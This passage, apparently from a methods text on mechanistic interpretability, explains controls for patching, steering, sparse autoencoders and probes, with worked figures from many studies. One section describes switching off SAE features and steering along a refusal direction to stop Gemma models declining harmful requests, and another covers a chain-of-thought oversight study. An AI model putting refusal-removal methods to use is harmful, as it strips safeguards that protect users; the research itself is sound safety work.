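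We can test whether the content of a patch matters by taking the activation from an unrelated example. We can also test whether its location matters. In *Benchmarking Arabic Dialects for Math Problems*, Abo Mokh, Lynn and colleagues (2026) compared maths problems translated into Arabic with versions that also used local names, places, currencies and numerals. They selected problems where a model got one version right and the other wrong, and patched activations between the versions at the words that differed. At the best layer, the model then answered 54.7 per cent of the problems correctly. Patching an unrelated stretch of text of the same length gave 35.7 per cent, so the location of the patch matters.

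But activations from the corresponding words of a different problem gave 52.3 per cent. The particular name or currency therefore accounted for at most 2.4 points, so Abo Mokh and colleagues leave open what information the activations carry. Without this shuffled control, the 19-point advantage over unrelated text would have looked like evidence that the model was using the specific names and currencies.

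### Passing the same input between checkpoints

Another problem is that activations patched from one version of a model into another may disrupt the receiving model regardless of what they represent. Dalton (2026) encountered this problem in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, a study of carries in addition, such as the 1 carried into the tens column in 27 + 15. The study covered three checkpoints of Olmo-3 7B, saved at different stages of training, and Dalton patched activations within and between two of them.

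The experiment inserted activations from a problem with the opposite carry, which should change one digit of the answer. The control inserted activations from the same problem, so that only the change of checkpoint could have an effect. Dalton then subtracted one from the other:

carry effect = effect of opposite-carry activations − effect of same-problem activations

Both effects are measured by how much the patch changes the log-probability of the digit predicted by the new carry, relative to that of the original digit. Patching activations between models on the same input was the main experiment in the earlier work on fine-tuning, but it is the control here because the question is about the carry, not the difference between checkpoints. When both activations come from the receiving checkpoint, the control replaces the original activation with itself.

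Dalton chose the layer and the length of text to patch by trying 93 combinations on 16 problems. On 64 new pairs of problems, the average carry effect was close to zero (−0.006 in one checkpoint and −0.016 in the other), and no patch produced the complete answer that the new carry implied. An exploratory sample of 15 pairs, taken from solutions the models had written freely, gave effects of 0.21 to 0.38, which would raise the odds of the predicted digit by 23 to 46 per cent. The effects on the complete answer were smaller. The patches therefore did not locate a carry that reliably controls the answer, although the carry could be spread over more tokens or layers than they covered.

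### Prompts whose answer did not change

A patch can increase a model's preference for an answer even when nothing had disrupted that preference. Researchers can control for this by applying the same patch to prompts where the behaviour under study did not occur.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, used this control to look for where a misleading hint changes a model's answer. They gave a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that a Stanford professor favoured a particular wrong option. In 48 cases, the model answered correctly without the hint and switched to the professor's option with it. The researchers patched activations from the run without the hint into the run with it and measured how much of the model's original preference for the right answer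 returned.

Li and colleagues ran seven tests, varying the layers, the token positions and the way of choosing them. None established that patching restored more in the changed cases than in matched questions where the answer had stayed the same. In one test, they scanned six layers and 24 token positions (144 places) in 33 changed cases and 33 controls, and at first found a positive difference. But the difference was negative when they patched the selected places together, and also when they chose places on some changed cases and tested them on others.

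This doesn't prove that no such place exists, because the score divides by the effect of the hint, which differs between the two groups. Suppose the right answer leads the professor's option by 3 without the hint. The hint lowers this lead to −2 in a changed case and to 2 in a control. A patch with the same effect in both cases, adding 1 to the lead, scores 1/5 = 0.2 in the changed case and 1/1 = 1 in the control.

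Li and colleagues also set negative scores to 0 and scores above 1 to 1, which hides further differences. They warn that their negative differences do not show that the mechanism is weaker in the changed cases. Reporting the change in the lead alongside the ratio would avoid much of this problem, as it would have with the arithmetic metric.

### When gradient estimates of patching mislead

Exact patching needs a separate run for every component, so large searches usually rely on attribution patching, which estimates all the effects from one backward pass. As before, each estimate is the sensitivity of the score times the change in the activation. It is exact if the score changes linearly with the activation, but can be badly wrong otherwise.

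Suppose a head divides its attention between two names, and the share on the correct name depends on the difference between their attention scores. The share is 0.9975 at a difference of 6 and 0.0025 at −6, so a patch that moves the difference from 6 to −6 lowers the share by 0.995. But the slope at 6 is only 0.0025, so the estimated effect is 0.0025 × (−12) = −0.03. The search would therefore discard this head, even though the patch moves almost all its attention to the wrong name.

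Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, show that the leading part of the error is

error ≈ ½ × curvature × (change in the activation)²

where curvature is how fast the sensitivity itself changes. Because the error grows with the square of the change, a replacement value far from the original, as zero often is, makes the estimate less trustworthy. They divide the size of this error by the size of the estimate to get a reliability score. A score near 0 means that the estimate is probably sound, and a score near 1 means that the error may be as large as the estimate. In the attention example the estimated error is −0.18, so the reliability score is about 6 and the head gets flagged.

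Adding the estimated error to the original estimate gives −0.21, which is better but still far from −0.995. Zhang and Wang split large changes like this one into smaller steps and correct each step. With five steps, this reduced the error by up to 82 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B. The curvature has to include everything between the component and the output. A correction based only on the neuron's own curve gave errors above 750 per cent, which was worse than no correction.

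In Geng and colleagues' experiments on one InterpBench model, circuits from EAP, which uses a single gradient, gave the full model's answer only 26 per cent of the time on average, while circuits from EAP-IG, which averages gradients along the path, always gave it. On acronyms, however, EAP did slightly better, at 84 per cent against 83 for EAP-IG. A single gradient is often good enough, but we can't know this for a new task without checking.

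Researchers can check the estimated ranking by running exact patches, with the same prompts and replacement values, on three groups of components: the top of the list, those with a high reliability score, and a random sample of the rest. Testing only the top of the list exposes false positives but would miss the head in the attention example. If the exact effects differ from the estimates in sign or order, the ranking needs correcting before anyone builds a circuit from it. As in cross-model patching, researchers also need to run an exact patch on all the chosen components together.

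### Which choice suits which claim

| Claim | Replacement value | Control or check |
|---|---|---|
| This component carries what distinguishes two prompts | Activation from the matched prompt | Wrong token position; activation from an unrelated example |
| The task needs information from this component | Optimised constant, or the mean if fitting is impractical | Removal of similar components |
| The model fails if we delete this component | Zero | Removal of similar components |
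| These components suffice | Resampled values or activations from matched prompts, then the mean | Random sets of the same size and type |
| This circuit is better than that one | At least two kinds, the same for both circuits | Agreement with the model's answers on new prompts |
| A hint acts at this place | Activation from the run without the hint | Prompts whose answer did not change |
| Two checkpoints represent a quantity in the same way | Activation from the other checkpoint on a problem where the quantity differs | The same input passed between the checkpoints |

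Zero is the right choice when the claim is about deletion, for instance if someone plans to remove heads to make a model smaller. It is a poor choice for claims about information, because the damage may come from an activation the model would never produce. When matched prompts are hard to write, resampled values are a reasonable substitute, provided the donor prompts have different answers from the original prompt, since a donor with the same answer may supply the information the experiment was supposed to remove.

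## Comparing subspaces and sparse features with plain alternatives

A localisation claim can be narrower than a head or a layer. A researcher might claim that one direction or a small subspace of an activation encodes a particular variable, such as the carry in an addition. Researchers usually find these directions and subspaces by training, so the natural baselines are directions that require no training.

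Distributed alignment search (DAS) starts from a hypothesis about a variable. The researcher chooses an activation and a few random perpendicular directions in it, then patches only the part of the activation along those directions from one prompt into another. Training adjusts the directions until the model's output changes as the hypothesis predicts.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no hypothesis. It learns to rewrite any activation x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

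x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

The encoder computes the strengths z, nearly all of which are zero for any one activation, and the decoder stores the directions d. Training rewards a sum that closely matches the activation using few nonzero terms. Researchers hope that each dictionary entry, called a feature, stands for a single concept.

Four plain alternatives rule out different explanations:

- Raw dimensions are the separate numbers in an activation, just as the model stores them. If they do as well as learned features, the learning has added nothing.
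- Principal components are the directions along which activations vary most. Finding them takes no labels and little computation.
- The full activation vector is everything at that layer and token. If patching all of it works equally well, the experiment has found a layer and a token but not a subspace.
- Random directions of equal length show what any push of that size would do.

### A shared benchmark

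Mueller and colleagues built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) to compare methods on fixed prompts, models and scores. Its tasks are IOI, two-digit addition and subtraction, simple multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, school science questions from the ARC test, and RAVEL, which covers the country, continent and language of cities. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B.

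One half of the benchmark covers methods that find circuits. Each method supplies circuits of different sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the model's connections to all of them, and the benchmark plots faithfulness against size. The area under the curve is larger when the circuits do the task well. The area between the curve and 1 measures how far the circuits are from behaving like the full model, so 0 is best.

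On arithmetic in Llama, this second score was 0.75 for random circuits and 0.22 for information flow routes, a method that compares vectors inside the model without patching. EAP and EAP-IG scored 0.01 or less when they used activations from matched prompts. Random circuits are a weak baseline here, because a method would also score 0.75 if its circuits recovered nothing at any size up to half the model's connections, the largest size tested apart from the whole model. Information flow routes still did worse than random circuits on IOI in Llama, scoring 0.83 against 0.74.

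In the other half of the benchmark, each task comes with a simple algorithm that the model might be using, and the method has to find where the model stores one of the algorithm's variables. For addition, the variable is the carry. The prompt 17 + 25 has a carry, and 30 + 47 has none. If a subspace holds the carry and nothing else, patching it from the second prompt into the first should change the answer from 42 to 32. The score is the percentage of pairs for which the model gives exactly the predicted answer.

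SAE features, principal components and raw dimensions all go through the same selection step, which trains a mask to keep those that best produce the predicted answers. This makes raw dimensions a strong baseline for SAEs, because the two differ only in the units the mask selects from. DAS has an extra advantage because it learns its directions from the labelled examples instead of selecting from a fixed set.

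### The results on arithmetic

Mueller and colleagues tested every layer at the last token of the prompt and at the last token of the second number. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions for the carry.

| Method | Gemma-2, average layer | Gemma-2, best layer | Llama-3.1, average layer | Llama-3.1, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 31 | 35 | 54 | 65 |
| Raw dimensions | 33 | 43 | 47 | 58 |
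| Principal components | 32 | 44 | 37 | 56 |
| SAE features | 32 | 44 | 38 | 55 |
| Full vector | 29 | 35 | 35 | 45 |

The floor for these figures is about 25, the score of a patch that does nothing. Half of the pairs are random, and in about half of those the carry is the same in both prompts, so the predicted answer is the original one.

The other pairs always differ in the carry but keep parts of the sum fixed. In the paper's example, 17 + 75 receives its carry from 11 + 71, so the expected output is 82, which is also the answer to 11 + 71. If all pairs in this half work the same way, a patch that copied the whole answer without isolating the carry would score about 50. In Llama, DAS at its best layer scores only 15 points higher.

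Mueller and colleagues consider the Gemma-2 results no better than chance and see only faint signs of success in Llama. Only Llama encodes a two-digit number as a single token, which may explain the difference. The results may also be weak because the models don't use a carry, or because they store it in a form that no linear subspace can capture. Dalton, patching Olmo-3 7B, also found no carry that reliably controls the answer. The ranking of methods on Gemma-2 means little because none of them located a carry.

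The methods worked on the other tasks, so the comparison there is more informative. SAE features had a lower average score than raw dimensions in all 16 comparisons that cover both, including the two on arithmetic. At the best layer, SAE features were ahead by one point in three of the 16. DAS had a higher average than raw dimensions everywhere except on arithmetic in Gemma-2. For example, on the city task in Llama, DAS averaged 75 for the continent, raw dimensions 68 and SAE features 64.

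This is good evidence that a standard SAE is a poor tool for locating a variable someone has already defined. It does not test whether SAEs are useful for their other purpose, suggesting variables nobody has thought of.

Patching the full vector shows how much a high score can depend on the choice of variable. On the science questions in Llama, patching the full vector at the best layer transferred the answer itself 100 per cent of the time, compared with 99 per cent for DAS. The vector evidently contains the finished answer by that layer, so a high score there does not show that a subspace is precise. For the position of the right option among the four, the full vector scored 72 per cent and DAS 84 per cent. Of the two comparisons, only this one is evidence that the subspace separates one variable from another.

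### What the 2025 shared task added

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition based on MIB, in which research teams ran their methods on the same data. Three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. Averaging the scores of several existing methods helped, as did dropping connections whose estimated effect changed sign between samples of prompts. There was little left to gain on arithmetic, where the best area under the faithfulness curve rose from 0.99 to 1.04.

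One team entered two methods that extend DAS with non-linear functions, so that the search for variables can combine directions in more complicated ways. On the city task in Llama, the simpler method raised the average score from 75 to 84 for continents, from 58 to 70 for countries and from 63 to 72 for languages. On the carry, it averaged 53, against 54 for ordinary DAS, and the best layer stayed at 65, so researchers have not found the carry with more flexible features either.

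Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible enough search can find almost any variable, including ones the model doesn't have, because the search itself can learn to compute them. A better score therefore doesn't prove that the search found a better location. A useful control would be to run the same search with scrambled labels, as Eftekharizadeh did for hints, and see how much of the score remains.

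### A direction that works by opening a dormant pathway

Ordinary DAS can also mislead. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) show in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that intervening on a direction can change the output exactly as predicted even though the model never uses that direction to carry the variable.

To patch along a direction v of length 1, we measure how far each activation extends along v and transfer only that amount:

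patched = original + (extent of donor along v − extent of original along v) × v

Suppose an MLP block's activation has only two coordinates. The first differs between prompts, but no later part of the model uses it. The second is 0 on every prompt, but a nonzero value would change the model's answer. The activation is (2, 0) on the Eiffel Tower prompt and (−2, 0) on the Colosseum prompt. Patching either coordinate from the Eiffel Tower run into the Colosseum run has no effect, because the first is unused and the second is 0 in both runs.

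The two activations have components √2 and −√2 along the diagonal, v = (1, 1)/√2. Patching along v therefore adds 2√2 × v = (2, 2), and the result is (0, 2). The second coordinate now has a value that no real prompt produces, and the model may well answer "Paris". The patch uses the difference between the activations in the first coordinate, which doesn't affect the answer, to change the second coordinate, which does affect the answer but carries no information on real prompts.

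Patching a direction that the network doesn't use to compute its output can have exactly the same effect as patching the one it does use. Makelov and colleagues describe a small network that turns an input x into three hidden values (x, 0, x) and computes its output as 0 times the first, plus 2 times the second, plus the third. The output is always x, and it comes entirely from the third value. If the input is 3 and we patch along the diagonal of the first two values from a run with the input 5, the hidden values become (4, 1, 3) and the output is 2 × 1 + 3 = 5, the same as if we had patched the third value.

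We can detect this by patching the whole component. If we copy the first two values from the run with the input 5, the hidden values become (5, 0, 3) and the output is still 3. We should be suspicious when a subspace seems to control the behaviour but patching the whole component that contains it has no effect.

Another check is to split the direction into the part that later layers can read and the part they can't, then patch along only the readable part. If the direction carries the variable, most of the effect should remain. In the example, the effect disappears because the activation along the readable part is 0 on every prompt.

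MLP blocks are especially prone to this problem. In GPT-2 small, each block has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the neurons' activation space have no effect on later computation. On IOI, DAS found a single direction in the layer 8 MLP block that seemed to encode which name came first, although Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from that block. DAS also found a direction for the same information in the residual stream after layer 8, and that direction passed further tests of the mechanism.

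One objection is that the distinction depends on the choice of coordinates. Makelov and colleagues concede this for the small network, where rotating the three hidden values makes the misleading direction the one that carries the input. In a real model, such a rotation would have to mix an MLP block's neurons with the residual stream, which are separate parts of the model. A block might also hold two real signals that normally cancel, and patching the whole block would then hide them. Makelov and colleagues find this implausible because it would have to happen in nearly every MLP block between two communicating components.

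The whole-component check is much less useful in the residual stream, where patching the full activation nearly always changes the answer. Makelov and colleagues argue that directions in the residual stream are less prone to the illusion. Most of the DAS results in MIB come from the residual stream.

### SAEs with random parts

For SAEs, a natural worry is that the usual scores would look good whatever the SAE had learned. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this by preventing part of the SAE from learning. Their main experiments use layer 12 of Gemma-2 2B and dictionaries of 73,728 features. They compared fully trained SAEs with three restricted versions:

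- a frozen decoder, whose directions stay at their random starting values while the encoder learns when to use them;
- a frozen encoder, where random weights settle what each feature responds to, and only its threshold and its direction can adapt;
- a soft-frozen decoder, whose directions can move, but only while they keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values.

The table gives results on four common measures, where higher is better. The rows come from different SAE designs and settings, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

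| Measure | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variance reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Accuracy of written descriptions | 0.90 | 0.88 | | |
| Recognising a topic from one feature | 0.70 | | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Editing one fact about a city | 0.72–0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

For the second measure, one language model describes a feature from the texts that activate it most, and another uses the description to predict which of 100 texts activate the feature. The editing score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often other facts stay the same.

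Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the restricted SAEs match the trained ones. That is fair for recognising topics, where a dictionary of random directions did exactly as well as the trained SAEs. The test picks the best of 73,728 features for each topic, so some will predict the topic by chance. A claim that an SAE "has a feature for" something is therefore weak if the only evidence is that one feature predicts it.

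On the other measures, the close match comes from the soft-frozen version, whose decoder can still learn a great deal. A direction can keep a cosine of 0.8 with its random starting value and still reach a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that value, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. In this model's 2,304 dimensions, nearly all directions are almost perpendicular to a random starting direction. The versions with a fully random half scored about 0.25 lower on reconstruction and roughly 0.1 or more lower on editing, so these two scores do measure something that training provides.

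A separate test with artificial data gives a stronger reason for doubt. Korznikov and colleagues built 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time, and trained four SAE designs on them. When all features were equally common, three of the designs reconstructed about 67 per cent of the variance but recovered almost none of the features, and one of the three found only 3. The fourth design, which fixes the number of active features for every activation, recovered 99.9 per cent of the features. When some features were much rarer than others, as they probably are in real models, the fourth design recovered 43 per cent and the others recovered 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them common features.

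Korznikov and colleagues present this as a criticism of the scores and not of SAEs as such. Anyone who proposes a new SAE can train the frozen versions alongside it and report the margin on each measure. (Training an SAE on an untrained network is a different control, which removes what the model has learned and leaves the SAE intact.)

### Sparse interventions against dense ones

SAE features would be more convincing as the location of a behaviour if changing them altered that behaviour with less disturbance than dense steering, which pushes the whole activation along one direction. In *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) tested this on refusal, a model's tendency to decline harmful requests. They switched off groups of SAE features in a single layer and compared the results with those of dense steering. They counted an attempt as a success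 only if it stopped the refusal and the output was coherent.

The comparison depends on what "less disturbance" means. Luo and colleagues first matched the two methods on the total change to the activations, relative to the activations' size. In Gemma-2-9B, the sparse method's success rate was higher by 0.094, 0.104 and 0.066 at three sizes of change, with no measurable loss in general knowledge or maths at the two smaller sizes. This looks like good evidence that the features are a precise location for refusal.

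But the dense steering was spread across every layer and changed each one only slightly, while the sparse method made its whole change in layer 20. Luo and colleagues therefore added two stronger baselines, both confined to layer 20. One steers along the ordinary refusal direction, and the other along the part of that direction that the chosen SAE features can express. The table gives the success rates.

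| Size of change | SAE features off | Dense, same layer | Dense, within the features' span |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 0.135 | 0.170 | 0.142 |
| 0.20 | 0.163 | 0.221 | 0.200 |
| 0.31 | 0.209 | 0.496 | 0.414 |

Dense steering in the same layer reversed the sparse method's advantage, doing better at every size, and a second automatic judge gave the same order. Only the smallest gap, 0.007 at the top right of the table, could easily be due to chance. At the largest size, the sparse method also scored 11 or 12 points lower on school maths problems. Its earlier lead therefore came from acting in one layer rather than on sparse features.

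This comparison is still not perfectly even. Switching features off can only remove what is already active, whereas researchers can steer as strongly as they like. Luo and colleagues also chose the SAE features by their similarity to the dense refusal direction, so the experiment doesn't show what effect features chosen another way would have.

The sparse method beat all-layer steering by much more in two other models. In Llama-3.1-8B it led by 0.30 to 0.38. In Gemma-2-27B it had a success rate of 0.75, while dense steering reached at most 0.43 with more than twice the change. Luo and colleagues did not run the same-layer baselines on these models. Since a same-layer baseline reversed the result in the only model where they tried it, these leads are not yet evidence that the features are a better location.

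### Three nulls for a steering direction

Steering along a direction that predicts a variable well may not control that variable. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, trained simple classifiers to predict from a model's activations what kind of event would come next in a story it was writing. Prediction was most accurate in Gemma-4-31B, but steering that model along the classifier's direction did not control events as intended in a pilot with 30 stories per condition. In OLMo-3.1-32B, where prediction was less accurate, strong steering made events involving relationships more or less common as intended.

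Even when steering works, the effect may depend little on the direction chosen. The simplest null baseline is a random direction of equal length. Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, steered a small Qwen model from English to Chinese along a direction that separates the two languages. The share of Chinese characters rose from almost nothing to 0.994, compared with 0.027 for the random direction. Steering from Chinese to English cut the share from 0.890 to 0.001, while the random direction reduced it only to 0.866. These large gaps leave little doubt that the direction matters.

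Most effects are smaller, and for these a random direction is a lenient test because the model may hardly use it. Raj therefore also used the two stricter controls described earlier, shuffled labels and equal disruption of unrelated text. The comparison covered 109 combinations of model, behaviour and steering strength, with 20 directions of each kind per combination. Raj fixed all the combinations before running the controls.

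For the shuffled-label null, Raj kept the same pairs of examples but swapped the "good" and "bad" answers in each pair with probability one half, then computed and rescaled the direction as usual. For the equal-disruption null, Raj adjusted the strength of a random direction until its effect on the model's next-token probabilities, measured on 48 unrelated prompts, was within 10 per cent of the real direction's effect. The adjustment succeeded in 95 per cent of attempts.

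The real directions raised the probability of the intended answer by 0.124 on average, while each of the nulls raised it by less than 0.005. Results vary across individual combinations, and the table shows how many had a real direction that beat the 97.5th percentile of its nulls.

| Null | Llama 2 | Llama 3.1 | Mistral | Qwen2.5 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal length | 22 of 23 | 29 of 32 | 30 of 30 | 24 of 24 | 105 of 109 |
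| Shuffled labels | 22 of 23 | 17 of 32 | 21 of 30 | 19 of 24 | 79 of 109 |
| Equal disruption | 21 of 23 | 27 of 32 | 24 of 30 | 20 of 24 | 92 of 109 |

Shuffled labels are the hardest null to beat, although their average effect is also near zero. This is probably because random swaps rarely balance exactly. The shuffled direction retains a little of the real one if slightly more than half the pairs keep their original order, or a little of its opposite if slightly fewer do, and rescaling magnifies what remains. These effects cancel on average, but a single shuffled direction can have a sizeable effect either way, which reporting only the null's average would hide.

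With only 20 draws, p cannot fall below 1/21 (about 0.048), so Raj treats the counts as descriptive. The results support the claim that these directions matter for their behaviours in most settings, but they don't show that each direction is the only one that would work.

### Random directions and features are not always neutral

A random control can have effects of its own, so it is unsafe to treat it as "no effect", as researchers often do. Shih and colleagues' random direction in Qwen had some effect, and the experiments on refusal contain a more serious case. When Luo and colleagues switched off 1,600 random SAE features in Gemma-2-9B, refusal hardly changed, but accuracy on school maths problems fell from 0.70 to 0.38. Switching off the 1,600 features chosen for refusal lowered accuracy only to 0.66.

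The chosen features caused a loss of 4 points and random features a loss of 32, so comparing the two would make the chosen features look remarkably harmless. A claim that an intervention leaves other abilities intact should be tested against the untouched model. The broad knowledge test would not have revealed the damage done by random features, since they lowered that score by only about one point.

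Using the same number of random features also doesn't guarantee an equally large change to the activations. In Gemma-2-27B, 1,600 random features changed the activations by 2 per cent of their size, while the 1,600 chosen ones changed them by about 28 per cent. Most SAE features are inactive on any given text, so switching off a random set may change little. The random set had no effect on refusal in this model, but that is weak evidence that refusal depends on the chosen features in particular. A better control would draw random features that are about as active as the chosen ones on the same prompts, or add random features until the change is equally large.

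The number of random directions also matters. Jung and colleagues used a single random direction, perpendicular to the real one and equally long, as the control for their stories. One direction can reveal an effect that any perturbation would produce, but it can't show how much the effects of random directions vary. If each direction is tested on a hundred generated stories, it may be better to test ten directions on ten stories each.

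## Ruling out untrained networks and surface cues

Comparing a component or direction with random ones from the same network shows whether the choice of part matters, but not whether the result required training or access to the network's internals. An untrained network might give the same score, and so might a simple rule applied to the input text.

Both problems are common in probing. A probe is a small classifier, often linear, that researchers train to predict some property from a model's activations. A probe can accurately predict from layer 12 whether a film review is positive even if layer 12 does not represent sentiment, because the probe learns from labelled examples and the activations still carry much of the input text.

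| Baseline | What the researcher changes | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | Random weights replace the trained ones | The input and the architecture are enough |
| Shuffled labels | The labels no longer match the property | The probe can learn almost any labelling |
| Surface-cue predictor | The predictor sees simple features of the text and no activations | The text gives the answer away |

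Shuffled labels can be a weak or a strong baseline, depending on how they are assigned. If every example gets a random label, accuracy on new examples should fall to chance, and a higher score means something is wrong with the test. The control tasks that Hewitt and Liang introduced in 2019 are more demanding because the false labels keep some of the structure of the real ones. For instance, each word could get a random but fixed part of speech, so that "run" counts as an adverb wherever it appears. A probe can then do well on new sentences by memorising words, so its accuracy on the real labels is evidence about the model only to the extent that it exceeds its accuracy on the false ones.

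### Beakers whose contents never changed

*Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021) asked whether language models keep track of the things a text describes. Its Alchemy texts list the coloured liquids in seven beakers, then give instructions to drain, pour or mix them. Li and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict each beaker's current contents from the activations at the words that first described it. The two models, BART and T5, process the text in both directions, so later instructions can affect those activations.

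| Predictor | Beakers right (%) |
|---|---|
| Probe on T5 | 75.5 |
| Probe on BART | 75.0 |
| Probe on an untrained network | 64.9 |
| Rule: the contents never change | 62.7 |
| Rule: always the most common state | 32.4 |

The untrained network scores within 11 points of the trained ones. Li and colleagues put more weight on how often the probe got all seven beakers right, which was 14.3 per cent for T5 and 0.4 per cent for the untrained network. The baseline that assumes nothing changes scored zero on this measure, but it must fail whenever an instruction has changed any beaker.

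Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, split the results by what had happened to each beaker. In 62.7 per cent of cases, its contents were the same as at the start. In another 24.9 per cent it had started with some liquid and ended up empty, and an instruction such as "Drain the fourth beaker" often gives that answer by itself. The probe was right in 86.8 per cent of these trivial cases and in 3.1 per cent of the remaining 12.4 per cent. Its overall accuracy is therefore roughly

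0.876 × 86.8 + 0.124 × 3.1 = 76.0 + 0.4 = 76.4

Cases that require tracking a change contribute 0.4 points to that total.

The split also shows that the original surface rules were weak baselines, because each used only one cue. A rule that answered "empty" for every emptied beaker and otherwise repeated the original contents could reach 87.6 per cent, well above either probe.

The same cue weakens the claim about location. Li and colleagues found that the probe did best on the words describing the correct beaker, especially the colour words. On the words for any other beaker, it barely beat always guessing the most common state. They compared this test to a control task and concluded that the model stores a beaker's state roughly where the text mentions it. But the original colour word is usually part of the answer, so we would expect the same pattern from a network that only retained each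 word at its own position.

They also ran a patching experiment, which is better evidence that the model uses the information. They took a text in which one beaker is drained and replaced the activations for a second beaker's description with those from a text in which the second beaker is drained. T5's next instructions were then consistent with both beakers being empty 75.4 per cent of the time, compared with 37.9 and 29.1 per cent for the two unpatched texts. But both texts describe emptying a beaker completely, so this experiment also covers only a trivial kind of change.

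Kim and Schuster don't conclude from the low score on non-trivial cases that the models were unable to track entities, because the beaker task also requires some arithmetic and knowledge of how colours mix. They therefore designed a task with objects in seven boxes, in which up to 12 operations put objects in, take them out or move them. In the basic version, every operation that empties a box names its contents. Their surface baseline picks up to three random objects from the clauses that mention the box, which is much harder to beat than guessing among all the objects in the text.

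They also report accuracy separately for boxes whose contents changed. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) separates the results in a similar way, because copying the initial description is enough when no operation has affected the box. (The 72-head circuit in Llama-7B comes from prompts without any operations, so it is evidence about looking up an initial description.)

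### What happens when the boxes change

In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used probes to test whether CodeLlama-13B updates a representation of all the boxes as it reads. They probed the last token of the question "Box 1 contains the" and counted only objects mentioned in the text.

Probes trained to predict which box contained each object stayed below 0.3 in accuracy, where chance is about 0.12. Probes trained to predict only whether an object was in the queried box reached nearly 0.9, where chance is about 0.5. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the first group scored at most 0.2 and the second about 0.8. As a baseline, Tang and colleagues also trained probes to detect whether the text had mentioned an object. These did well, so the activations contain information about other objects, but apparently not about which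 box each one is in.

They conclude that the model collects the relevant facts about one box when the question arrives, rather than keeping a running record of the boxes. They also looked for the box's previous states in earlier layers, where they should appear if the model worked through the operations in order, and did not find that pattern.

This method is fragile because the model handles a removal by attaching a tag that suppresses the object everywhere, not only in the box it came from. Tang and colleagues used this mechanism to predict several kinds of error, which they then confirmed in the model's answers. Cancelling the tag fixed some of these errors. Such successful predictions are stronger evidence than probe accuracy, since a probe can succeed on information that the model never uses.

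*Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026) studied only the models' answers. In its short stories, up to four objects move between up to four places, and the model passes if it gives the correct final location a higher probability than a wrong one. Accuracy in the Pythia models rose from 53.5 per cent with 70 million parameters to 89.6 per cent with 12 billion. People averaged 79.3 per cent on the corresponding task, which Pythia reached at 410 million parameters. Two models with about 70 billion parameters were almost perfect.

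They tested for surface cues by varying how recently the story had mentioned the object and by replacing familiar objects with invented words or implausible things. The models did about as well with the replacements, so they weren't relying on where familiar objects usually are.

The two studies are compatible, because a model can answer correctly after several changes without having updated a record of the whole scene as each change occurs. The form of the question also matters, since Drożdż and Heilbron ask where one object is, whereas the box task asks for everything in a box. The last sentence about an object may be enough to locate it, so a rule that gives the last place mentioned with the object is a suitable surface baseline for the stories.

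### A length rule against probes for reasoning errors

Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, compared probes with the best predictors they could build without activations. They studied 4- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models on hard maths problems. To locate the failing step in a wrong solution, they cut the solution off at various points and let the model continue several times from each. They defined the failing step as the first from which the success rate stays at or below 10 per cent.

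They decided in advance that a probe would count as using information in the activations only if its AUC exceeded that of the strongest alternative by at least 0.05. For detecting a wrong answer, the probe's AUC was 0.81 in both models. A classifier that used eleven features of the text, such as how often the model checked its work or backtracked, scored 0.78 and 0.77. The probe therefore beat guessing by 0.31 but the text features by only 0.03 and 0.04. The lead over the text features is unlikely to be due to chance, and adding the probe's score to them did improve prediction, but the lead is smaller than the required 0.05.

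For locating the failing step, the surface baseline was extremely simple:

predicted step = f × (number of steps − 1), rounded

The rule picks the step a fraction f of the way through a solution, and the researchers fitted f on other problems. If f is 0.75 and the solution has 21 steps, the rule picks step 15 and scores a hit if the failing step is anywhere from 13 to 17. It works fairly well because failing steps typically come 70 to 75 per cent of the way through. In the 4B model, a probe trained to locate the failing step did not beat this rule in any of ten runs. In the 8B model, Subhnil and colleagues tested a different probe, and the rule beat it with all five training seeds. Random guessing would have been a weak baseline, because a probe can beat it just by learning that errors tend to come late.

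The activations may still contain the location. Averaging five of the 4B probes gave a predictor that beat the rule under one of two training settings, so those probes had picked up something besides length. The labels are also noisy, because they come from 4 to 16 continuations at each tested point. In about half the solutions, the probe's reading for the final step came from an earlier step by mistake.

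Another classifier used sparse features from a completed wrong solution to distinguish problems the model could not solve from problems where a single step had ruined the solution. It beat the best alternative by 0.055 in the 8B model and by 0.049 in the 4B model, so only the 8B result met the standard. The 0.006 difference is far too small to support different conclusions about the two models, so the margins are more informative than whether each one met the standard.

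### Untrained models with high scores

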